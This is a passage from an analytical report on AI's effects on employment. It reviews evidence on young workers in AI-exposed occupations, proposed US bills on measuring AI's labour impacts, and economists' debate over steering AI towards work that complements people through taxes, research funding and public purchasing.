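McAfee uses the term "upstream governance" for building rules and institutions before anyone knows the effects. In his essay on Geekway, he acknowledges that the effects may be smaller than people fear, or that existing institutions may cope with them. Some of the new measures may also turn out to be bad ideas. His rewrite therefore asks for the capability to respond instead.

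An agency needs recent data and a way of getting money to people before it can respond quickly to a wave of displacement, and both take time to build. McAfee's text and the original would support much the same work in the first year, including the surveys of employers and the repair of old benefit systems. They differ on attempts to influence the technology, such as a tax credit for AI that complements workers. The original encourages such proposals with the words "incentives" and "steer", both of which McAfee deleted.

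Laws with triggers are harder to classify as either upstream governance or a fast response. McAfee might welcome one as a fast response, since payments would start without a new vote. Without a trigger, his approach depends on Congress acting promptly once the effects are visible. One reader commented on his essay that, after well over a decade, Congress had still done nothing about the harm social media does to children. But to write a trigger, legislators have to choose the threshold and the size of the payments before they know what AI will do to jobs, which is upstream governance by McAfee's definition.

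## Better data and research on AI and jobs

Three of the letter's organisers had already set out what they think it takes to "understand the economics of transformative AI". *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists nine "Grand Challenges" for economists: growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, relations between states, information flows, safety, human well-being, and the transition from the present economy to a new one.

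They also define transformative AI numerically, as AI that makes total factor productivity grow at least three to five times as fast as it has historically, according to a blog summary of the agenda by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Total factor productivity is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. If it grew by 4 percent a year instead of 1 percent, it would double in about 18 years rather than about 70.

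The three economists' agenda includes questions about jobs, such as whether AI will largely displace workers or raise demand for labour in some areas, and how societies could prepare for sudden mass unemployment. Other questions have little to do with the labour market, such as how AI will change deterrence between states, or what people would live for if machines could do essentially all work.

Most of these questions concern an economy that doesn't exist yet, so surveys can't answer them and economists have to use models and scenarios instead. But one question is how to detect early signs of explosive growth, and governments have a similar interest in detecting job displacement while it is still small. They need statistics to do that, and the ones they have are poorly suited to it.

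### What official statistics miss

Even the basic count of American jobs is uncertain when first published. Gould reports in *A weakening labor market* that payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026 and that the government revised its figures for the two previous months down by a total of 78,000. Revisions of that size could easily hide an effect of AI on a few occupations.

A bigger problem is that the surveys ask little about AI. In *AI and the American Workforce*, written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Palagashvili (2026) explains that household surveys record a person's occupation but not how AI has changed the tasks in it. An accountant who used to prepare tax returns and now corrects an AI system's drafts still appears in the statistics as an accountant. Business surveys ask firms whether they use AI, but the agencies do not routinely link the answers to records of those firms' hiring,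 departures and pay.

Survey answers also depend on the wording of the question. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms about AI used "in the production of goods or services." It then began asking about AI used "in any business function," and the share of firms that said yes rose from 10 to 17 percent. Estimates of the share of businesses that used AI in 2025 range from 9 to 78 percent, depending on the source and definition.

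Private payroll records are available sooner and are more detailed, but they leave out the self-employed. Palagashvili, a labour economist at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, counted applications to register businesses with no apparent plans to hire. Between early 2024 and early 2026, these applications rose by 26.8 percent in sectors such as finance and professional services, where AI exposure is high, and fell by 0.4 percent in construction and wholesale trade. Some young people who are missing from payrolls may therefore be working for themselves. The applications do not show whether they chose to or could not find an employer who would hire them.

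### Five measures of exposure

Researchers can seldom see who uses AI at work, so most compare occupations by their *AI exposure*, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. Lichtenberg reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, compared five such measures a week before the letter came out.

| Source of the estimate | What it captures |
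|---|---|
| Chat logs from Anthropic's Claude | What people use AI for |
| Chat logs from Microsoft's Copilot | What people use AI for |
| Human experts' judgement of which skills AI could replace | What AI could do |
| ChatGPT's own rating of its usefulness for each task | What AI could do |
| Job advertisements that mention AI skills | What employers look for |

The measures based on chat logs give consistently lower figures than the other three, which don't account for whether anyone has adopted AI for a task or would find it worth the cost. Slok found that the five measures differ most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, among the jobs people most often describe as at risk. A tax preparer could score high on one measure because AI can fill in the forms, and low on another because few preparers use it to do so.

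*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) mainly uses a score based on GPT-4's ratings of the tasks in each occupation. A task counts as 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, as 0.5 if that would require extra software built on the model, and as 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks. A high score means AI could save a lot of time, which might lead an employer to cut staff or to take on more business with the same staff.

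### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson's team applied these scores to records from ADP, which handles payroll for other firms. They followed a fixed set of firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and measured how employment had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

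Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group, so there was no widespread displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment has fallen by about 11 percent since 2022 in the two most exposed groups and risen by about 10 percent in the other three. The two most exposed groups now have about 19 percent fewer young workers than they would if they had grown at the same rate as the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

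Earlier versions of the paper gave headline figures of 13 and then 16 percent, which came from a regression that adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole. The 19 percent comes from a simpler measure, so it is not directly comparable with them. By that simpler measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left or lost those jobs fell, at least as much as it did in less exposed jobs.

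Brynjolfsson and colleagues have some evidence that AI is involved. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether people hand a task over to it or work on the task with it. Occupations where people handed over more tasks lost more young workers. Where handing over was one standard deviation more common, growth in young workers' employment was about 10 percentage points lower. This association was steadily weaker for older workers. In occupations where people mostly worked with Claude, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. A general slowdown in hiring would not obviously produce that pattern.

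But their result is much weaker once they account for education. Young workers' employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference was 9.1 points, with a standard error of 5.3. After they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8.0 points, with a standard error of 5.7, which is compatible with no difference.

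Something unrelated to AI may be hurting the jobs that graduates do, or AI may be hurting them because it is good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach. In the second case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. The regression cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which is some evidence against the first.

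Researchers also dispute the timing. Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the diagnosis that AI is the cause "flawed". They found that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates do affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately.

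The August update to the Canaries paper adds that by November 2022, exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs, so the later decline was more than the end of a pandemic boom. Something else that began in 2022 could still have caused part of it.

It is also unclear how well the ADP firms represent the country. They are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, and the gap is bigger in their data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a plain summary of the update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause, and they plan to keep measuring. The Canaries Dashboard, described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), now tracks employment by age and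 exposure every month.

### Studies that found no clear effect

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looked at the whole labour market and reached a more reassuring result. As its researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, they measured how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, because if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations at greatest risk.

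Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI was in wide use. It found no visible relation between exposure to AI and employment or unemployment. The lab reported the same in June 2026, in a passage that Platformer quoted, and again found no clear link on 14 October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

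Both the Yale and the Stanford results can be true. If a company with 100 programmers replaces five beginners with five experienced people, its mix of occupations stays the same, but it employs five fewer beginners. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a decline among them barely changes the total. The Yale result is therefore only weak evidence about beginners, though it is good evidence against mass displacement so far.

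*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) challenges the Stanford findings more directly. Fairlie and Wu used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households, to look for a jump in graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026. They chose that summer because it might be the first in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to be visible. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

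This makes a sudden crisis for graduates unlikely. Good first jobs could still be disappearing more slowly without raising unemployment, since a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed.

Other researchers look for jobs that employers never created. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) report an estimate that the American economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. They suggest that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment. The estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued, and it cannot separate the effects of AI from those of higher interest rates or excess hiring during the pandemic.

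### Comparing firms, and other countries

Researchers can avoid the problem with exposure scores by comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't. Ramp, which manages companies' expenses, and Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, found that heavy adopters of AI increased their headcount by 10 to 12 percent compared with similar firms that adopted it more slowly. The increase was about the same for early-career staff. The Windfall Trust points out that the adopters may have grown by taking customers from their rivals, in which case total employment may not have risen.

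Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini, of Harvard, made the more basic criticism that growing firms buy many things, including AI. A software company that has just won a large contract might hire thirty people and buy AI subscriptions in the same month, without one causing the other. The study is useful evidence that heavy AI use and hiring can go together, but it does not show that AI leads firms to hire.

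Firms also report little effect on employment. In a survey that Palagashvili cites, about 95 percent of American firms that used AI said it had not changed their total employment. Forty-four percent said they used it to assist workers and 10 percent to replace tasks. But a manager may not know how many people the firm would have hired without AI.

Palagashvili also cites Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's study of Denmark, where researchers can link surveys about AI to government records of individual workers and their employers. These records are more reliable than managers' recollections. Humlum and Vestergaard found little effect on earnings or hours at workplaces that had adopted AI. But both measures cover only people who already have jobs, so they would leave out young Danes whom no firm hired.

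In Britain, by contrast, researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI, starting in 2022 as in the United States, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Finding the same pattern in a second country makes a purely American explanation less likely, but interest rates could still be a cause because they rose in both countries at about that time.

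Together, the studies give governments good reason to watch the hiring of young people, but they don't show how many jobs young people have lost to AI.

### New questions in official surveys

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act is the main proposal in Congress to improve the surveys themselves. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in December 2025, and his co-sponsors include Democrats John Hickenlooper and Maggie Hassan. It would add questions about AI to the Current Population Survey of households and to two Census Bureau surveys of businesses. AI developers and firms that use AI could also volunteer adoption data to the statistical agencies.

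Employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). The Labor Department would set up a research hub, track how workers move between jobs that AI affects, and develop ways to measure which tasks AI could automate.

Households have little reason to lie in a survey, but their answers can be wrong because some people don't know that the software they use contains AI. Voluntary data from companies may be skewed, because a developer whose customers mostly use AI to assist their staff has more reason to share its records than one whose customers use it to replace them. An employer could avoid the layoff disclosure by cutting jobs gradually or by not replacing people who leave. If AI is mainly reducing the hiring of beginners, as the ADP records suggest, most of its effect would not appear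 in layoff notices.

Banks chaired a hearing on AI and the workforce on 29 July 2026, held by a subcommittee of the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee. Several witnesses supported the bill, according to Rev's transcript, *AI Effects on Workforce Hearing*. Carol Rogers, director of the Indiana Business Research Center, asked Congress to set standard definitions so that researchers could "compare apples to apples." Ken Clark, who runs the workforce board for Indianapolis, was more worried about losing the entry-level jobs in which people learn to become senior staff than about mass unemployment.

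Palagashvili wanted the bill to go further. The most useful change proposed in the written testimony would link firms' answers about AI to existing federal records of hiring, departures and earnings. Researchers could then check whether a firm that reported no effect on employment had stopped hiring. Firms that adopt AI would still differ from those that don't, which was also a problem for the Ramp and Revelio study, but researchers could compare the same firms before and after adoption.

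Palagashvili also asked that the wage records employers already file include each worker's occupation. Officials can currently see from these records that a bank employs fewer people, but not whether it has lost clerks or programmers.

### Quarterly reports from employers

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would require federal agencies, publicly traded companies and some private companies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how AI had affected their workforces, including jobs cut and added (Urwin, 2025, *Is AI Actually Killing Jobs?*). They would have to report within 30 days of the quarter's end, and the department would have to publish a report and send it to Congress within 60 days of the quarter's end.

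The Secretary of Labor, together with the Treasury and the Securities and Exchange Commission (the stock market regulator), would decide which private companies to include. They would consider each company's workforce, value and effect on employment.

It is hard to decide which job losses to attribute to AI. Suppose that in one quarter an insurer loses a large client, closes an office, buys an AI system to handle claims, and dismisses 200 people. It could report 200 job losses from AI or none, and defend either figure. As Platformer notes, companies often have an incentive to lie about why they eliminated a job. A struggling company can look modern to investors by blaming AI, while a profitable one can avoid public anger by blaming weak sales. The Labor Department could check the 200 dismissals against payroll records, but those records don't include the reason for them.

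The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas already counts job cuts that employers attribute to AI, and it recorded 48,414 in the United States in the first ten months of 2025. A legal duty to report would cover more employers and make lying riskier. But an honest manager would still have to work out how to divide 200 dismissals among three causes, and counting the people a firm decided not to hire would be even harder.

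In *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, the research organisation GovAI also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers it is likely to displace next. It recommends further work on measurement. GovAI reviewed six bills that members of Congress introduced between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that they concentrate on collecting data and on training. The bills are PREPARE, the Clarity Act, the Workforce of the Future Act, the AI Workforce Training Act, the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act and the Economy of the Future Commission Act.

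Neither PREPARE nor the Clarity Act appears to have passed either chamber. Both lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### What AI companies could disclose

AI companies can see what people ask their systems to do, which is information that no employer or statistics office can collect. Much of the evidence linking the decline in young workers' jobs to automation depends on records that Anthropic chose to publish. Researchers have no right to similar records from every large AI company, and if a firm stopped publishing, they could be left without consistent data over time.

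OpenAI has also released a study, which found that 98 percent of its own employees had used Codex, its coding agent, in the previous month, compared with 17 percent of users at client organisations and 1 percent of individual users. The Windfall Trust criticises the study for measuring use mainly in tokens. Coding agents need more tokens for each request, so a rise in token use does not mean people are getting more work done.

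Tom Cunningham, one of the letter's organisers, and his co-authors have asked AI laboratories for different data: how much computing power they devote to training models, running them and doing experiments, and how many staff they employ. They need these figures to estimate whether AI could speed up its own development. That question bears more on the letter's claim about the next ten years than on the present job market.

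Researchers would need to connect a workplace's use of AI with its hiring to learn how AI affects jobs. They can see from a chat log that someone asked Claude to write a report, but not whether the employer then decided against hiring a junior analyst. PREPARE would allow but not require AI companies to share data on adoption, and the Clarity Act would collect employers' explanations rather than records of AI use.

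## Steering AI towards work that complements people

The letter's signatories name only one direction for policy, steering AI to complement people. *Steering* here means using taxes, subsidies, rules or public research to favour AI that does this.

Acemoglu, who signed only after helping to revise the first draft, had been arguing for this for over a decade. Axios quoted him as saying that steering AI "must be a first priority."

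Smith infers from *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu's 2023 book with Johnson, that Acemoglu added the steering clause, since steering is the book's main idea. The guess is reasonable, but at least two of the organisers could have written the clause. Korinek had been circulating *Steering Technological Progress*, a paper with Stiglitz, since 2021. Brynjolfsson has increasingly called for AI that complements people, and Acemoglu welcomed this in an August interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*. Acemoglu called redirecting AI his own "bugbear for almost two decades."

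### What Acemoglu means by redirecting AI

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (February 2026), Acemoglu, Johnson and the MIT labour economist David Autor set out the idea in detail. They define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. All three later signed the letter, as their research centre at MIT announced, but the letter does not commit its other signatories to the paper's views.

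They illustrate the definition with two imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. One uses cameras and sensors to guide an untrained person through each inspection, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do it. An airline that bought it would need fewer trained mechanics, whose median pay was $79,000 in 2024. The other would also keep the planes flying, but it would make a mechanic's training more valuable by suggesting tests, filling in the paperwork and generating practice cases.

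Many tools that help workers still don't meet the definition. Acemoglu and his co-authors sort technologies into five kinds: those that make workers better at their present tasks, make machines better at theirs, move tasks from workers to machines, let less expert people do experts' work, or create new tasks for people. They consider only the last kind unambiguously good for workers. For example, computer networks and automatic lighting gave electricians new work planning and installing complicated cabling. Acemoglu also told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that doing existing work faster is not enough.

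On the Cato Institute's podcast, Cochrane complained that the signatories had not identified a market failure. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson had already described one. Workers whose special knowledge a firm depends on can bargain for a share of its profits. Managers then have a reason to make those workers replaceable, even with a machine that lowers the firm's overall productivity, as long as shareholders end up with more. The three economists cite research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

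They also blame AI companies' pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or exceed people at all intellectual work. MIT Sloan reports that Acemoglu called this ambition "the enemy of pro-worker AI" because it draws attention away from tools designed for people. This complaint is harder to test because, as he and his co-authors acknowledge, there is no authoritative estimate of how much AI development goes into automation. They rely on anecdotes instead.

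### When steering is worth its cost

Suppose a country can choose between two technologies. With the first, the economy produces $100 billion a year, of which workers receive $40 billion and owners of capital $60 billion. With the second, it produces $98 billion, but workers receive $50 billion and owners $48 billion.

If the government could move money between people for free, it should choose the first technology and transfer $10 billion to the workers. Each group would then have $50 billion, which is better for the owners than the second technology and no worse for the workers. But taxes discourage some work and investment, and benefits cost money to administer. If every dollar that reached the workers cost the owners $1.30, the same transfer would leave the owners with $47 billion. The second technology would then be the better choice, even though the economy would produce less. In this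 invented case, steering is worthwhile whenever getting a dollar to the workers costs the owners more than $1.20.

The first main result of *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) is that a country gains more from steering when its safety net is less efficient. Without steering, firms choose the technology that maximizes output. A small change from that technology loses almost no output but can still change wages noticeably, so a little steering is worthwhile whenever redistribution has any cost.

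Korinek and Stiglitz also derive the tax that would lead firms to the best choice if the government could not redistribute at all. For one kind of labour, such as warehouse work, the formula in their 2025 version comes down to:

τ = −(∂w/∂A) × Cov(u′, ℓ)

Here τ is the tax on using more of technology A, and ∂w/∂A is how much the warehouse wage rises when firms use more of it. The last term compares how much warehouse work each person does (ℓ) with how much an extra dollar is worth to that person (u′). If warehouse workers are poorer than average, this term is positive. A technology that raises their wage then receives a subsidy (a negative τ), while one that lowers their wage is taxed. The full formula adds the same calculation for every other kind of labour and for capital.

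In their 2021 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz apply the theory to automation. In a simple version, the share of tasks that firms automate equals the share of income that goes to capital owners. If firms would automate 40 percent of tasks, a government that gave the owners' welfare a weight of 20 percent would prefer that they automate between 20 and 40 percent. It would not choose 20 percent, because the economy would lose too much output.

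In this theory, some tools that sound helpful to workers reduce their pay. If an app lets each driver carry twice as many passengers, but fares have to fall by more than half to fill the cars, drivers earn less per hour. Korinek and Stiglitz think something like this happened in ride-hailing. Acemoglu and his co-authors calculate that the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average. The apps created work for many people but made it worse paid, so a government that wanted to complement drivers would have had to decide whether that counted as success.

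### Why steering weakens as AI gets stronger

The second main result qualifies the first. As technology lowers the value of labour, steering at first becomes more worthwhile, because low earners need more help and transfers become more expensive as they grow. Beyond a certain threshold, steering becomes less worthwhile and the best policy shifts towards redistribution.

This is partly because a given percentage rise in wages adds less to workers' income when wages are a smaller share of national income. If wages make up 60 percent of national income, a policy that raises them by 10 percent gives workers an extra 6 percent of that income. If wages make up only 5 percent, the same policy gives workers an extra 0.5 percent and may still reduce the country's output by as much.

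Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes the extreme case as Y = A F(K, L + M), where Y is output, A is now the general level of technology, K is ordinary capital, L is labour and M is machines that can do anything a worker can. Because L and M are added together, an employer doesn't care which does the work, and nobody will pay a person more than the machine costs. If a machine-hour cost $30, the hourly wage could be $30. If the cost fell to $3, the government could keep the wage at $30 only by taxing every machine-hour $27, nine times what the machine cost. The country would also lose much of what cheap machines could produce.

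The letter's argument for acting now fits poorly with steering, the one direction of policy it names. The signatories point to a possible transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution, and in the most extreme version AI could do nearly all work. Steering would then have the least effect. It suits a future in which AI is strong enough to push down wages but people still do much of the work.

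In June 2026, a month before the letter he helped organise appeared, Korinek told the Bank of England that steering becomes "less powerful and less desirable" if labour's role in the economy declines. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article on the Institute for New Economic Thinking's website, he argues for steering AI to buy time while governments build institutions that share income without relying on jobs.

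That plan makes sense if steering can still give societies more time. Korinek said in the press release that societies may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Changing the tax code could take much of that period, and companies would then need more time to design different products in response. The model gives no date for the threshold, so nobody can say how long steering would remain useful.

Acemoglu avoids the problem because he expects much slower change. He and his co-authors cannot rule out AGI, but they believe it is distant and think it foolish to treat its arrival as certain. In a July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, he expects AI to be able to take over less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years, according to a Chinese translation published by the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Steering could work well in an economy that changes this slowly,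 but the letter's second sentence describes a very different one. The argument for steering is therefore strongest under the forecast that least explains the letter's urgency.

The letter's phrase "benefits society" could also cover goals other than complementing workers. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that as labour loses economic value, steering AI should focus less on workers' productivity and more on human well-being directly.

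### Taxes on wages and on software

American tax law already influences whether firms hire people or buy machines. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated an effective tax rate on labour of 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The rate on software and equipment was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the tax reform of 2017.

Depreciation rules account for about half of that fall. When a company buys equipment, it normally deducts the cost from its taxable profit over several years. *Bonus depreciation* lets it deduct much of the cost at once. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* presents limiting this allowance as a main remedy. Congress let the allowance shrink from 2023 and restored it in full in 2025, so the 2020 estimates are only a rough guide to today's rates.

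An invented firm needs to process invoices and can either hire a clerk or buy an AI system. The clerk would take the job for $45,000 a year after tax. The system would cost $200,000 and last five years, so it would lose $40,000 of its value each year, and investors want $16,000 a year after tax on the money they put in. The tax on labour applies to the clerk's whole wage, while the tax on capital applies only to the investors' return. The clerk therefore costs the firm $45,000 / (1 − labour tax rate) a year, and the system costs $40,000 + $16,000 / (1 − capital tax rate).

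| Tax rates | Yearly cost of the clerk | Yearly cost of the AI system | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | $45,000 | $56,000 | Clerk |
| 25.5% on labour, 5% on software | $60,403 | $56,842 | AI system |
| 20% on both | $56,250 | $60,000 | Clerk |

At the estimated rates, taxes make the system about $3,600 a year cheaper than the clerk, so the firm buys it. Without taxes, the clerk would be $11,000 cheaper. If both were taxed at 20 percent, a rate chosen here for illustration, the firm would hire the clerk.

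Taxes change the outcome only in close cases like this one. If the system cost $100,000, its yearly cost would be about $28,400 before the change and $30,000 after it, and the firm would buy it either way. As AI gets cheaper, a plausible tax change will reverse fewer decisions. Many firms also rent AI by subscription, so a change in equipment taxes would affect them only if the supplier, which owns or leases the computers, passed it on in the price.

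Close cases are still worth getting right, because the firm gains little from automating them while somebody loses a job. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that the best tax rates for the United States would be about 18 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital. Adopting these rates would raise employment by 4 percent and reduce the range of automated tasks by about the same proportion. Overall welfare would rise by much less, the equivalent of 0.38 percent of consumption. The government would also have to replace the revenue lost from lower taxes on wages.

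Some evidence suggests that cheaper equipment can help workers. The same three economists cite a study by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, which compared American counties that benefited more and less from bonus depreciation. Where firms benefited more, investment rose by 3.3 percent and employment by 2 percent, with no change in wages. For example, a factory that buys a bigger oven may need more bakers. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* adds that a cashier replaced by a self-checkout machine can do other useful work in the shop.

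If Congress can't cut taxes on labour, Acemoglu and his two colleagues would lower the tax on capital slightly, from 10 to 8.4 percent, and add a separate 12.9 percent tax on machines used for tasks that people do comparatively well. A bakery could then buy better ovens cheaply but would have less reason to replace its bakers. They estimate that employment would rise by 1.6 percent. However, tax officials would have to decide which machines replace people and which help them, and that is much harder than applying one rate to everything.

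In their 2026 paper, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson ask only for the simpler reform, which is to tax hiring and training a worker at the same rate as investing in equipment or software. They do not propose a rate.

### Research money and public purchasing

Governments can also steer AI through the research they fund. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson think is enough to make a difference. They would spend some of it on studying how people and AI systems can work together well, because some combinations perform better than either alone and others perform worse. They concede that most frontier research now takes place in companies, which hired nearly 70 percent of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004.

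Korinek suggests in the INET article that public research funders could require applicants to assess how their inventions would affect different kinds of workers. This requirement would be easy to introduce, but applicants would have an incentive to predict good effects, and few computer scientists can forecast a labour market.

Governments have more influence as customers. In the United States, public insurance paid for $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers 92 percent of spending on schools. Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest that Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, could set payment rates for care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools. Nurse practitioners could then handle cases that now go to doctors.

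They point out that government money has spread technology quickly before. About 10 percent of American hospitals had electronic health records in 2009, when Congress passed a law that paid hospitals to adopt them and penalized those that didn't. Nearly all had them within a decade. This shows that public money can get hospitals to buy a technology, but not that officials can pick the version that complements the staff.

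The remaining proposals in the February paper range from competition policy to copyright. In his July essay, Acemoglu narrowed his list to four policies: equal tax rates on labour and capital, subsidies for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising, and markets in which experts could sell high-quality data. IANS's *AI discussion should focus on ‘pro-worker’ systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026) described the essay as a warning to the industry to change course. The measures differ in how much officials would have to know about AI's effects.

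| Measure | Must officials judge which AI complements workers? |
|---|---|
| Equal taxes on hiring and on equipment | No |
| Stronger competition policy against dominant technology firms | No |
| Payment or legal protection for people whose work trains AI | No |
| Looser licensing, so that AI-assisted workers can take on more tasks | No |
| A say for workers in how employers use AI | No, the workers judge |
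| Research grants, prizes and demonstration projects | Yes |
| Purchasing in health care and education | Yes |
| A special tax on automation | Yes |

### Can anyone know enough to steer?

Smith thinks steering is close to impossible, because inventors do not know how businesses will use what they invent. James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power in 1765, so he could not have known whether his engine would create more jobs than it destroyed. Smith's modern example is Hinton's failed prediction about radiologists. If a government had believed Hinton and taxed scan-reading AI to protect radiologists, it would have held back a tool that turned out to help them.

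Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, goes further and argues that the effect on workers depends on the economy, not the technology. Suppose AI software halves the labour needed to draw up a will. The same software would leave firms that write wills needing more staff if lower prices led three times as many people to have one, but fewer if nearly everyone who wanted a will already had one.

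Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson describe an AI assistant that tells cleaners which product removes a stain and checks that they have finished the job. They compare it with Flex, the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers, and guess that the technology is much the same. They call the cleaning assistant potentially pro-worker because its designers meant to give workers more independence, but admit that they cannot forecast whether employers will use it the way Amazon uses Flex.

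The economist Joshua Gans finds the definition itself paradoxical. In *WTF is pro worker AI*, he argues that expertise is expensive because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people an expert's abilities will usually make those abilities cheaper. Universal schooling did this to reading and writing, and nobody calls schooling bad for workers. He also finds no clear connection between the market failures described in the February paper and the policies it recommends.

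Gans is right about several of the policies, such as building up AI expertise in government, but there is a clear reason for the tax reform, which corrects a measurable difference in how the law treats people and machines. Smith's objection doesn't apply to it either, because Congress can equalise two tax rates without predicting which inventions will complement people. The law already favours machines over people, so leaving it unchanged also influences the direction of technology. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo show that in their basic model, once taxes on labour and capital are set correctly, the government has no further reason to interfere with firms' decisions to automate.

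Such a reform is only modest steering, however, because it would stop pushing firms towards automation but would not push them towards tools that complement workers. When Acemoglu and his two colleagues take into account that companies choose which technologies to develop, they want the government to do more, which again requires forecasts.

The radiologists are also weaker evidence against steering than Smith suggests. In their 2021 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of doctors who both diagnose and advise patients. If patients need the two services together, cheaper diagnosis can make the advice more valuable. Economists can therefore recognise how automating one task might help the person who does the others. Predicting whether it will requires knowing how strongly demand responds, which is usually the hardest thing to measure.

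A tool's effects are much easier to judge once people have used it. In 2024 a Chinese delivery platform gave couriers with hearing impairments a chatbot that phoned customers for them. Researchers found that it closed the gap in customer ratings between these couriers and others. A government could pay for small trials like this one and expand those that raised workers' pay. Such trials would be less useful for predicting how a whole industry might change over ten years.

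Smith also objects to who would do the steering. He imagines a panel of experts handing out rewards and punishments more or less at random, which would make innovation riskier without protecting anyone. On Geekway, McAfee detected "more than a whiff of dirigisme" in the letter, meaning state direction of the economy. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that millions of decisions by businesses and entrepreneurs, rather than a plan designed in Washington, shape a technology's effect on jobs.

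Acemoglu agrees with part of this. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), he assumes that competing companies and scientists are best placed to experiment, and he distances himself from older industrial policy, in which governments tried to pick promising sectors. He argues only that markets can systematically take innovation in the wrong direction. He also thinks the leaders of AI companies already have a great deal of influence over AI's direction. He asked of efforts to align AI with human goals, "Which humans? Whose objectives?" (quoted in Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks nobody steers AI today, but it doesn't show that officials would steer it better.

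In health care and education, governments have to make this choice themselves. A school district with money for one AI system has to choose between software that teaches children directly and software that shows a teacher which pupils are struggling. It may choose badly, but it can see within a few years how pupils and teachers fared, and buy something else when the contract ends.

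## Helping displaced workers into new jobs

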